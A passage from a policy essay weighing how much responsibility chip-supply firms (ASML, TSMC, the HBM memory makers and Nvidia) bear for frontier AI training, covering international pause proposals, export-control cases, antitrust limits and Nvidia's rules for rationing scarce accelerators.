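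These figures are simplified. A shortage of memory or packaging might stop the growth sooner, and governments could ration factory time so that AI didn't get all of it. Still, a policy meant to slow a few labs would first raise the price of phones and laptops.

Stopping only EUV would spare most of the chips in cars and power grids, because older DUV machines can make simpler chips by themselves. DUV machines also print most layers in advanced chips. Nearly all of the machines in a lithography line that ASML introduced in the early 1990s are still running, and ASML credits them with about two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones. But those phones would be of little use without their main processors, which require EUV.

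In later proposals for an international pause, the chip supply chain has a narrower role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such proposal, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks current methods of building AI could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some existing models exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. No one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators outside monitored buildings, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onward.

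Under this plan, factories would keep making chips and people could keep using current models. Export controls on chipmaking inputs, presumably including EUV machines, would keep countries outside the coalition from building their own supply. ASML would help prevent evasion, and inspectors in data centers would enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead. Most of these losses would fall on AI and the companies that have invested in it, whereas an EUV shutdown would affect nearly everyone who buys a phone.

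Inspectors could count new chips at the factories that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20, which makes them comparatively easy to watch. This is a reason to think TSMC is a better place than ASML for controlling AI chips, at least as long as nobody else can build leading-edge factories. ASML's role is to keep others from gaining that ability.

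A pause also works better as an agreement than as a decision by one company. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ASML could hold back everyone at once, but a private company would then be deciding how many computers the world may have, and the Dutch government might not allow that for long. Even if the critics' premise is right, it is doubtful that ASML ought to stop all sales by itself. It is easier to defend a duty to slow its expansion, put reporting conditions in new contracts, and tell governments what it knows about where the chips made with its machines go. Slower expansion would hurt other buyers too, so the reporting conditions are probably the better place to start.

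ASML is highly essential to AI compute but far removed from the labs. It knows only in general terms how its machines are ultimately used, but that knowledge is close to certain. It has strong leverage over chipmakers, but its leverage over labs is imprecise.

### A foundry that serves competitors

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, a company that wanted to sell chips usually needed its own factory or had to use someone else's, often a competitor's. TSMC offered to make other companies' chips and promised not to sell any of its own, a model the industry calls a pure-play foundry. Nvidia and AMD both share their most valuable secrets with TSMC because it doesn't sell accelerators that compete with theirs.

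Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication is in effect TSMC's share, since no other Taiwanese company makes such chips. It may be out of date, because the same number appeared in a 2021 industry report about capacity in 2019. For AI accelerators, TSMC's own claim of 99 percent is more relevant.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025. On revenue of $122 billion, that is more than $20 billion.

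TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and it said in July that it didn't expect an equipment shortage to constrain its expansion. If that is still true after Fouquet's admission in October, TSMC has more influence than ASML over how fast the accelerator supply grows in the next few years.

### "We only make what others design"

A foundry can argue that it only manufactures the chip. Nvidia decides what the chip is for, and TSMC makes it as it would any other. This is a reasonable defense against blame for the design. It also distances TSMC from the lab's purpose, because Nvidia develops and advertises accelerators for training large models, while TSMC would be just as willing to earn its money from phone chips.

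It is a weaker defense against the charge of knowingly helping. TSMC's engineers can tell from a processor's size and its connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it is a data center accelerator, but not which lab will use it. TSMC has promised its customers confidentiality, but promising not to share information doesn't mean TSMC lacks it.

English defamation law's treatment of printers suits foundries quite well. Under a 1996 statute, a company that merely prints a libel has a defense if it took reasonable care and had no reason to believe that it was helping to publish one. A printer doesn't have to check every fact in a book, but one who has read the manuscript and seen the problem loses the defense. TSMC sees the design of every chip it makes, though it doesn't deal with the end users. Critics of frontier training object to what large numbers of accelerators make possible, whoever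 owns them, so for their purposes TSMC knows enough that it can't plead ignorance.

The other difficulty with TSMC is that it allocates capacity. When orders exceed what its factories can make, TSMC decides how many wafers each customer gets. Suppose accelerators take up 12 percent of a factory's capacity and TSMC shifts another two percentage points to them from phone chips. The output of accelerators rises by a sixth, without any change in their design. TSMC can therefore favor AI over other uses of its factories even while treating Nvidia and AMD fairly, because both sell to AI labs.

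TSMC has a good reason to avoid judging its customers' purposes. Chip designers trust it because it has no stake in which of them succeeds, and if it refused one on moral grounds, the others would worry that they could be refused too. Publishing a condition that applies to every accelerator above a certain size would damage that trust less than making decisions about individual companies.

### The chips that reached Huawei

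A case that began in 2024 bears on how much TSMC knows in practice about where its chips end up. That October, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC. American rules had kept TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government. TSMC traced the processor to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

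Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. It also required foundries everywhere to presume that a processor made with 16-nanometer technology or better was a restricted AI chip, unless, for example, an approved designer had ordered it or an approved packaging company confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might be fined more than $1 billion, since the law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales.

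The rules have since tightened again. In November, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries may no longer judge a chip's performance by the customer's specifications, and that designers must prove their chips comply. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers even for 16- and 14-nanometer chips, which use technology about ten years old. The new controls threaten chip supplies for smartphones, televisions and cars.

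TSMC arguably should have known about the Sophgo order. It had the chip's layout, and before the ban it had made Huawei's original Ascend 910, which might have helped an engineer recognize the newer design. A little-known company was also ordering huge numbers of large AI processors, rather like the small-town doctor who kept ordering morphine. Heim told Reuters that TSMC shouldn't have made such a chip for any company based in China, given the risk that it would end up with Huawei.

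In TSMC's defense, Sophgo wasn't on any blacklist at the time, and TSMC reported the problem once it knew. Nothing public suggests that anyone at TSMC suspected Huawei and avoided finding out, so this looks more like a failure to ask than willful blindness. That is still enough for some blame under Lepora and Goodin's standard of what an accomplice could and should have known.

The case concerned Huawei and American export law, and no regulator asked whether the chips would train a dangerous model. But it undermines the claim that a foundry can't tell what it is making. Since January 2025 TSMC has had to sort its advanced chips for American regulators by designer and transistor count. It could use the same information to set conditions on accelerators for any customer. The pause in November also shows that a badly written condition can delay chips for televisions.

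TSMC can therefore restrict the supply of AI chips more selectively than ASML can. If it refused to make large accelerators until their buyers met some safety condition, it could still make phone processors and would risk about a fifth of its revenue. The refusal might not last, since Taiwan and the United States both have strong reasons to maintain the supply of accelerators. While it lasted, chip designers would face a long wait for manufacturing capacity at Samsung or Intel.

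TSMC is highly essential to AI compute and considerably removed from the AI lab. It has good knowledge of what kind of chip it is making but knows little about who will finally use it. It has strong leverage, which it can apply more selectively than ASML can.

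## Assessing makers of memory and advanced packaging

A processor fabricated by TSMC still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to become an accelerator. Labs could do without any one of the three companies that make HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), but not without all three. This raises a problem in judging their responsibility that doesn't arise with ASML.

### Why an accelerator needs stacked memory

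During training, a processor fetches numbers from memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. If the numbers arrive too slowly, the processor has to wait, a limit engineers call the memory wall. To see whether a system has hit it, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at arithmetic intensity, which is calculations per second divided by memory operations per second.

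Suppose, with invented numbers, that a processor can do 1,000 trillion calculations a second and its memory can deliver 4 trillion numbers a second. The processor stays busy only if it does 250 calculations with each number it fetches. If a step in training needs just 100, the processor runs at

100 ÷ 250 = 40 percent

of its full speed. With memory a tenth as fast, it would run at 4 percent, and a lab would need ten times as many accelerators to finish that step in the same time. An accelerator without HBM would therefore still calculate, but too slowly to be worth buying for a frontier training run. (A few companies, such as Cerebras, get around this by putting the memory on the processor itself, but the accelerators that labs mainly train on use HBM.)

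HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections, while an ordinary memory module has 64. HBM makers thin memory chips, stack them 8 or 12 high, and run tiny metal channels through the stack. The process is hard to master because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of working, only 0.99^12, or about 89 percent, of 12-layer stacks would work.

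An ordinary circuit board cannot fit thousands of wires into such a small space. TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts that layer on a base that connects to the board.

### Market shares and advance sales

SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to rounded figures from Counterpoint Research in Jie (2026), *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The research firm Bernstein estimated from Korean export data that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

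In October SK Hynix told investors that its HBM and its other DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, were effectively sold out through 2029. Customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). But SK Hynix was counting deals still under negotiation. Its signed long-term contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

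The evidence about Micron and Samsung is thinner. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of memory. It also says that Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes Samsung, too, as sold out until 2029.

Packaging is also scarce. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Orders already ran into 2027 by the summer (赵, *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*).

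| Supplier | Latest share | Sold ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% of HBM revenue | Through 2029, including deals under negotiation |
| Samsung | 33% of HBM revenue | HBM through 2027, possibly longer |
| Micron | 18% of HBM revenue | At least $150 billion of memory |
| TSMC | About 90% of advanced packaging (2025) | Into 2027 |

### The shortage as evidence

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory used for storage (Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). This is not exactly AI's share, because some supply agreements belong to phone makers such as Apple. Much of the memory in AI data centers also helps run finished models.

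Buyers' behavior during a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is better evidence of how much they need it. SK Hynix told investors that some customers were considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones so that the limited supply would go into more accelerators, since 96 layers make eight 12-layer stacks or twelve 8-layer ones. These customers would accept less memory per stack, but they aren't trying to do without HBM. SK Hynix has a reason to talk up demand to investors, though its customers also put down deposits, which they would be unlikely to do for something they could easily replace.

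IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, while SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. Under either forecast, a lab that lost its HBM supply couldn't simply buy from another supplier with spare stock.

### Moving factories from phones to AI

Memory makers partly caused the shortage of ordinary memory. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls the competition for factory space "a zero-sum game", because every wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia accelerator is one that can't be used for phone or laptop memory. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM then took about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so each gigabyte of HBM displaced about three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

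The cost to other buyers is easy to see. IDC put memory at 15 to 20 percent of the cost of a mid-range phone's parts in late 2025, and by August IDC (2026) reported that memory costs had risen more than 300 percent in a year. If memory was 15 percent of the bill and its price quadrupled, the whole bill would go up by

3 × 15 = 45 percent

Makers of cheap phones have thin margins and can't absorb higher memory prices. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, but expects iPhone sales to be hardly affected that year. The people who lose out are mostly those least able to afford a better phone.

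Nobody has a right to a cheap phone, and charging more for scarce memory isn't what critics of frontier training object to. But moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM weakens two excuses a memory maker might give. It can't easily claim to be a neutral carrier when it has reorganized its factories around one kind of customer. It also can't say, as ASML can, that restricting AI would hurt everyone else first, because phone buyers would probably be better off if SK Hynix moved wafers back to ordinary memory.

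The makers could reply that they only follow prices, which was fair in 2025, when HBM earned higher margins, but is less convincing now. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that newly agreed HBM prices for 2027 would significantly narrow the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Higher HBM prices would narrow the gap only if ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable, so moving some capacity back to it might cost a memory maker very little, at least for a while.

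According to the market researcher TrendForce, SK Hynix switched some capacity from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary DRAM in 2026, when problems with HBM4's data signals delayed customers' approval. However, some of that DRAM was for servers, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that large cloud companies are buying much of it. So a wafer diverted from accelerators could still end up in an AI data center.

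### What the memory makers know

The memory makers know that HBM goes almost entirely into AI accelerators, and SK Hynix also knows more about the final customers than its place in the supply chain suggests. It has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers, including major cloud operators, some of which train frontier models themselves. Those contracts cover other memory besides HBM, and most HBM still reaches the cloud through an accelerator designer. But SK Hynix negotiates five-year deals with cloud operators and forecasts for its investors how fast cloud operators' spending on data centers will grow.

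A memory maker probably doesn't know how much of its HBM will be used to train new models and how much to run existing ones, and the cloud operators may not have decided yet.

Public debate rarely mentions any of this. Akimitsu finds that models and cloud services receive the most scrutiny in the AI industry, while the steps further upstream receive little. Even people who want to stop frontier training tend to focus on other parts of the supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, name chip fabrication, hardware distribution and user access as the chokepoints. A memory maker that nobody criticizes has had fewer occasions to question its own conduct, which might slightly reduce its blame for past sales, though the sales were just as important to the labs.

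### Refusing at the packaging step

TSMC can refuse more selectively by withholding packaging than by withholding printing, because few customers outside AI would notice if it stopped offering CoWoS.

TSMC's hold on advanced packaging is weaker than its 90 percent share suggests. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. That is a serious delay, but much shorter than the decade or so that a rival EUV machine might need. Intel has a competing process called EMIB, and TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use packaging services from the American company Amkor, so other companies will have plants and experienced staff. If TSMC refused to package chips for AI labs, it would probably delay them by a few years at most.

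TSMC has expanded this step, planning for CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold over the five years. It built most of that capacity for AI accelerators, so it is hard to call the growth a side effect of serving all its customers.

### Whether one maker's refusal would matter

The three makers of HBM apparently have no spare capacity at the moment, so none of them can excuse supplying it by saying that the other two would do so instead. If SK Hynix stopped selling HBM, about half of the world's supply would disappear at first.

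The gap wouldn't last, because Samsung, the largest maker of DRAM, could convert more of its ordinary production to HBM, again at the expense of phone buyers. But HBM takes time to get right, as SK Hynix's trouble with HBM4 shows, and each accelerator designer has to test and approve it. A reasonable guess is a delay of a year or two.

Even a shortage that severe might not stop a frontier training run, because labs could outbid everyone else. In the earlier invented example, 18 percent of HBM went to frontier training. Out of every 100 units made now, the labs would then need 18:

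| Companies still selling | Units of HBM left | Enough for frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | Yes |
| Samsung and Micron | About 50 | Yes |
| Micron | 18 | Just |
| None | 0 | No |

Any one of the three companies is enough to keep the runs going, so the runs stop only if all three refuse.

The example understates the difficulty labs would face. Long-term contracts tie up much of the supply, and labs also need accelerators to serve paying customers, so they would have to give up income to keep training. They also want a bigger training run each year. Losing half the supply might not stop this year's run, but it could well make next year's smaller or later. Training would stop altogether only if all three makers refused, but one maker's refusal would still affect the size and pace of frontier training, so each maker can fairly be held accountable for its part in that.

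### Whether the three could refuse together

A joint refusal would probably be illegal without government approval. American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are rarely a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that it could forbid its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, even though higher fees might have improved their clients' defense.

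European law can exempt an agreement that brings wider benefits, but only if it doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The only three suppliers of HBM outside China would struggle to show that an agreement among them meets that condition.

In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. The case is a reason to doubt Akimitsu's claim that antitrust law can't reach the concentrated upstream steps because they lie in foreign or state hands, since it reached two Korean companies and Micron is American.

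Regulators would have good reason to be suspicious of a safety pact among memory makers, because cutting output raises prices. In the third quarter, with supply already short, SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit. Even a sincere joint promise to make less HBM could look exactly like a cartel. An agreement to sell only to labs that pass an outside safety review would be easier to defend, since the makers could sell just as much to other buyers, but competitors would still be agreeing on whom to supply.

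So it would be unfair to blame the memory makers for not refusing together. Each can generally still choose its own customers and set its own conditions lawfully, provided it decides independently. If SK Hynix published a safety condition and Samsung later adopted a similar one for its own reasons, there would be no agreement to punish, although openly inviting rivals to join could cause legal trouble. Governments could also impose the condition on all three makers, which would remove both the legal problem and the fear of losing orders to a competitor.

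American law generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule that would bind them all, even one that restricts competition. A memory maker may be right that it can achieve little alone and can't legally act with the others, but that excuse is much weaker if it has never asked for such a rule.

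## Assessing Nvidia's allocation of scarce chips

Companies further upstream affect how many accelerators the world gets. Nvidia also affects which labs get them, because it currently has more orders than it can fill.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centers. Nvidia has about 86 percent of the accelerator market. Three customers accounted for 54 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in April. In the next quarter, hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of the $89 billion in data-center products that Nvidia sold.

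### More orders than chips

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted that revenue would grow about 70 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied that it could double, but Nvidia's own suppliers couldn't keep up. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. If buyers want twice this year's amount and get 1.7 times as much, the share that goes unfilled is

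1 − 1.7 ÷ 2 = 15 percent

If this shortage were spread evenly, each buyer would get about a seventh less than it ordered, but in a queue the whole shortage falls on the buyers at the back.

The largest buyers reserve chips years ahead. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia accelerators over about two years. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of computing power. Nvidia expects a 4.25-gigawatt site to hold roughly 1.5 million accelerators, so 12 gigawatts would mean more than 4 million. Smaller buyers have to wait. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) relayed Taiwanese reports in November that new orders for the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators, would take 26 to 40 weeks.

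Some people doubt that the shortage is entirely real. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's products had become too expensive even for major cloud operators, just as the supply of wafers and memory was about to surge. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly responded with more financing deals for smaller clouds. This led to speculation that Nvidia was keeping prices high when it could have sold more chips for less. That is hard to reconcile with 40-week waits, but if it is right, Nvidia has even more control over who goes without chips. In November, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* noted growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. A glut would end most of Nvidia's power over individual labs, since it would no longer have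 to turn anyone away.

### Huang's rule

In April 2026, Huang described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how Nvidia allocates its chips. Nvidia first forecasts demand with its customers, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. A forecast doesn't reserve chips, so the customer must then place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data center isn't ready, Nvidia may supply someone else first. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers should be able to rely on the price it quotes.

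He also said that Nvidia deliberately avoids picking winners among AI companies, and that if it invests in one, it invests in all of them. Nvidia began as one of about 60 makers of 3D graphics chips, with a design so wrong that nobody would have expected it to succeed. The company also has a commercial reason to be even-handed, since customers who suspect favoritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD (Fortune, 2024).

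This is a fair way to run a business during a shortage, and an auction would probably have made Nvidia more money in the short run. But the rule doesn't depend on how carefully a lab works.

### How buyers get into the queue

A buyer's place in the queue depends on when it hears about a product, whether it can pay, and whether it has a building ready, all of which Nvidia influences.

Huang told the podcast that American labs hear first about Nvidia's most advanced technology and get the first chance to buy it. If they can't afford it, he added, "we even invest in them". By August Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs. It was also offering credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing power at a lab it didn't name. It had secured the land, power and building shells for OpenAI at the 4.25-gigawatt site, which will house only Nvidia's accelerators.

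Nvidia has done similar things for cloud companies. Huang said that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia accelerators, would not exist without Nvidia's support. He considered this consistent with not picking winners, since such companies came to Nvidia with their own plans and expertise. On the August call, Kress described Nvidia as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", meaning governments and the newer AI clouds. Nvidia has helped to decide which of them can order, though it may well treat them all alike once they have ordered.

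### Why rationing is a choice

A company that allocates scarce chips by queue chose that rule, so it is responsible for the rule's predictable effects and for each exception it makes. This is true even if it follows the queue strictly and never picks which labs fall behind. Similarly, if a hospital has ten donor kidneys for fifteen patients and follows its waiting list exactly, no surgeon picks the five who go without. But somebody decided that waiting time should count for more than urgency, and patients can ask for the reasons.

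Nvidia can't describe itself as a common carrier that serves every customer. According to Fortune (2024), its customers see each chip they receive as an advantage over rivals who missed out. A lab that gets its accelerators a year before a competitor can train its next model first.

A lab at the back of Nvidia's queue could order from Google or AMD, but Nvidia makes this harder by reserving capacity at some of the factories these rivals need. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. Nvidia has ordinary reasons to secure supplies.

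Still, turning a lab away may not stop it. Huang regrets that Nvidia didn't invest billions in Anthropic when Anthropic needed the money. Google and Amazon did invest, Anthropic used their computing power in return, and it became a leading lab. This suggests that a promising lab can find another supplier if a wealthy backer wants it to succeed, but one case can't establish how long a refusal would delay other labs, especially now that capacity is so scarce.

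As with ASML's machines, refusing one frontier lab during a shortage does little to reduce total frontier training, because the next lab in the queue gets the chips. Nvidia could reduce frontier training by giving more of its chips to other users, such as drug companies and universities, or by ending its financial support for labs. Kress said frontier labs were growing faster than their finances could support, and that labs backed by Nvidia's balance sheet would provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. She also said Nvidia could redirect the computing power to other customers. If she is right, Nvidia could stop financing frontier labs at a modest cost to itself, at least while the shortage lasts. Other investors might replace some of the money. Still, ending this support would be easier to justify than refusing to sell, because nobody is entitled to an investment from Nvidia.

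Huang's own statements make it harder for Nvidia to defend its sales to labs by saying that someone else would have made them. He said the company tries to do only what others wouldn't. It stays out of running a large cloud because others would do that anyway, but of its work on computing systems he said, "if we don't do it, I genuinely believe it doesn't get done". He also said that Nvidia invests in companies like OpenAI because they need it to. A chief executive has reasons to exaggerate the company's importance, but Nvidia can't claim credit for being indispensable and also use this defense.

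### Four ways to ration accelerators

| Rule | Racing between labs | Competition | Nvidia's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | Rewards ordering early | Favors buyers with money and a finished building | For the rule and its exceptions |
| Highest bid | Sends more chips to the labs keenest to lead | Favors the richest buyers | For profiting directly from the race |
| Strategic value to Nvidia | Keeps several labs close together | Helps small clouds, may deter use of rival chips | For each choice of customer |
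| Safety record | Could reward caution | Could favor established labs | For the quality of its judgments |

Filling orders first come, first served gives Nvidia the least discretion over individual labs. But it rewards a lab for committing to a huge training run years ahead, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Once it has committed, the lab has chips arriving and debts to pay, which makes it harder to stop.

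An auction would be more open, since everyone could see why a buyer lost. It would also shift accelerators from universities and smaller companies to frontier labs, which can usually pay more. The total supply would stay the same, but frontier labs would train on more of it, and Nvidia would earn more as the race between them intensified.

Allocating by strategic value means favoring the customers who do most for Nvidia's future. Nvidia has a strategic reason to help smaller clouds, because its biggest customers, such as Amazon and Google, also design their own accelerators. Huang denies that Nvidia gives smaller clouds priority in order to prop them up. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Amazon and Google tell Huang before they announce new chips, partly because they don't want to surprise a supplier they still depend on. Buyers who merely suspect that loyalty affects supply may hesitate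 to use a rival's product.

Supporting several labs at once is good for competition but may make the race more dangerous. A lab that could delay a model for testing if it had a two-year lead will be tempted not to if its lead is only two weeks. Huang welcomed the closer race when Nvidia reported its August results, saying that one lab had driven the buildout a year earlier and that there were now "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". But a single lab far ahead of everyone would also be dangerous, because it would have a great deal of power and nobody to check it.

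Giving priority to labs with good safety records is the only one of these rules that addresses the critics' concern. Moving accelerators to careful labs reduces the risk if those labs are much safer than others. If frontier training is dangerous however carefully a lab does it, the rule only changes who imposes the risk. Labs might also respond to the rule by putting more effort into looking safe than into being safe.

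Nvidia could combine two of the rules by setting a minimum safety standard and running a queue for every lab that meets it. This would give Nvidia less discretion than ranking labs from best to worst, and labs would know in advance what they had to do.

### Whether a chip company should judge labs

Nvidia is not obviously competent to judge a lab's safety. Its engineers know how to make a training run fast, but they can't learn from that whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Specialists disagree about how to test for such things. Nvidia could hire some of them, but it would still be judging companies it partly owns.

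Nvidia's right to judge labs is even more doubtful. Marciniak describes companies that control access to important infrastructure as exercising a kind of private governance. The danger to people's rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected can't get an effective review. A secret safety ranking by Nvidia would closely fit this description, and it could ruin a lab because of a mistake or a grudge.

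However, much of the description already fits how Nvidia allocates chips. A lab that waits 40 weeks can't easily check whether the queue was fair, and it has nobody independent to appeal to. So the objection is a good reason to limit Nvidia's discretion, but it doesn't show that Nvidia should ignore safety while using that discretion for other purposes.

Judging safety would also carry an antitrust risk. A company is free to choose its customers, but not to refuse them in order to protect a monopoly. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. If Nvidia's safety rule happened to exclude labs that train on Google's accelerators, regulators would probably suspect a similar motive. Akimitsu uses the economists' term "foreclosure" for denying downstream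 rivals a bottleneck input. The labs are, in a small way, Nvidia's rivals too, because it publishes its own models, called Nemotron.

Nvidia could reduce these problems as a cloud operator could, by publishing a safety requirement for all large customers. Outside reviewers would have to apply it, including to the labs Nvidia has invested in.

The White House may have provided a starting point. On December 3 it said that Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

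Because Nvidia participates, it is harder for the company to argue that safety is only the labs' business. Nvidia could also ask to see a lab's audit before accepting a large order, but an audit of internal controls doesn't establish that the lab's next training run is safe. Nvidia's own auditors might never ask how it chooses its customers.

### What Nvidia knows about its chips

Nvidia is well informed about the leading labs. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia named Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and three others as companies "scaling compute aggressively", and listed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, among the reasons that more computing power leads to better models. Nvidia also assigns engineers to work inside the labs. Huang called their number "insane" and said they often double the speed of a lab's software, which for a lab short of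 accelerators is almost as good as receiving twice as many. Some of this work is for running finished models, but it still brings Nvidia much closer to the labs than a seller that only ships hardware.

Nvidia knows much less about chips that pass through intermediaries. On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China.

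Huang said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then go to data centers and cloud companies, and that the smuggling happens further down this chain. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, he replied that the people renting it are "not my customers". Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Nvidia says it has complied with export controls. It has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, and has created new compliance posts. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

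In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of spending years increasing profits at the expense of national security. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised in his to find out who knew what, and when. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

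Huang's denial covers customers Nvidia believed were diverting chips, but it leaves open whether Nvidia should have asked some customers more questions. Now that its chief executive has acknowledged the smuggling, Nvidia has a stronger duty to ask. Huang said that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, but during a shortage Nvidia could get answers by giving priority to those that do.

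Chip smuggling does little to excuse Nvidia's sales to frontier labs. Losing track of a server in Southeast Asia doesn't make Nvidia any less aware of what OpenAI does with accelerators at a site Nvidia secured for it.

Nvidia is hard to replace for a year or two and is close to the labs. It knows a lot about what the largest labs are doing and can influence which labs advance.

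## Assessing data-center developers and electric utilities

Nvidia's accelerators need a building and enough electricity to run, and both have become hard to get. The local electric utility is often the only company that can connect a site to the grid. Its position looks similar to ASML's, except that a lab can avoid a utility by building somewhere else.

### Why power and buildings limit training

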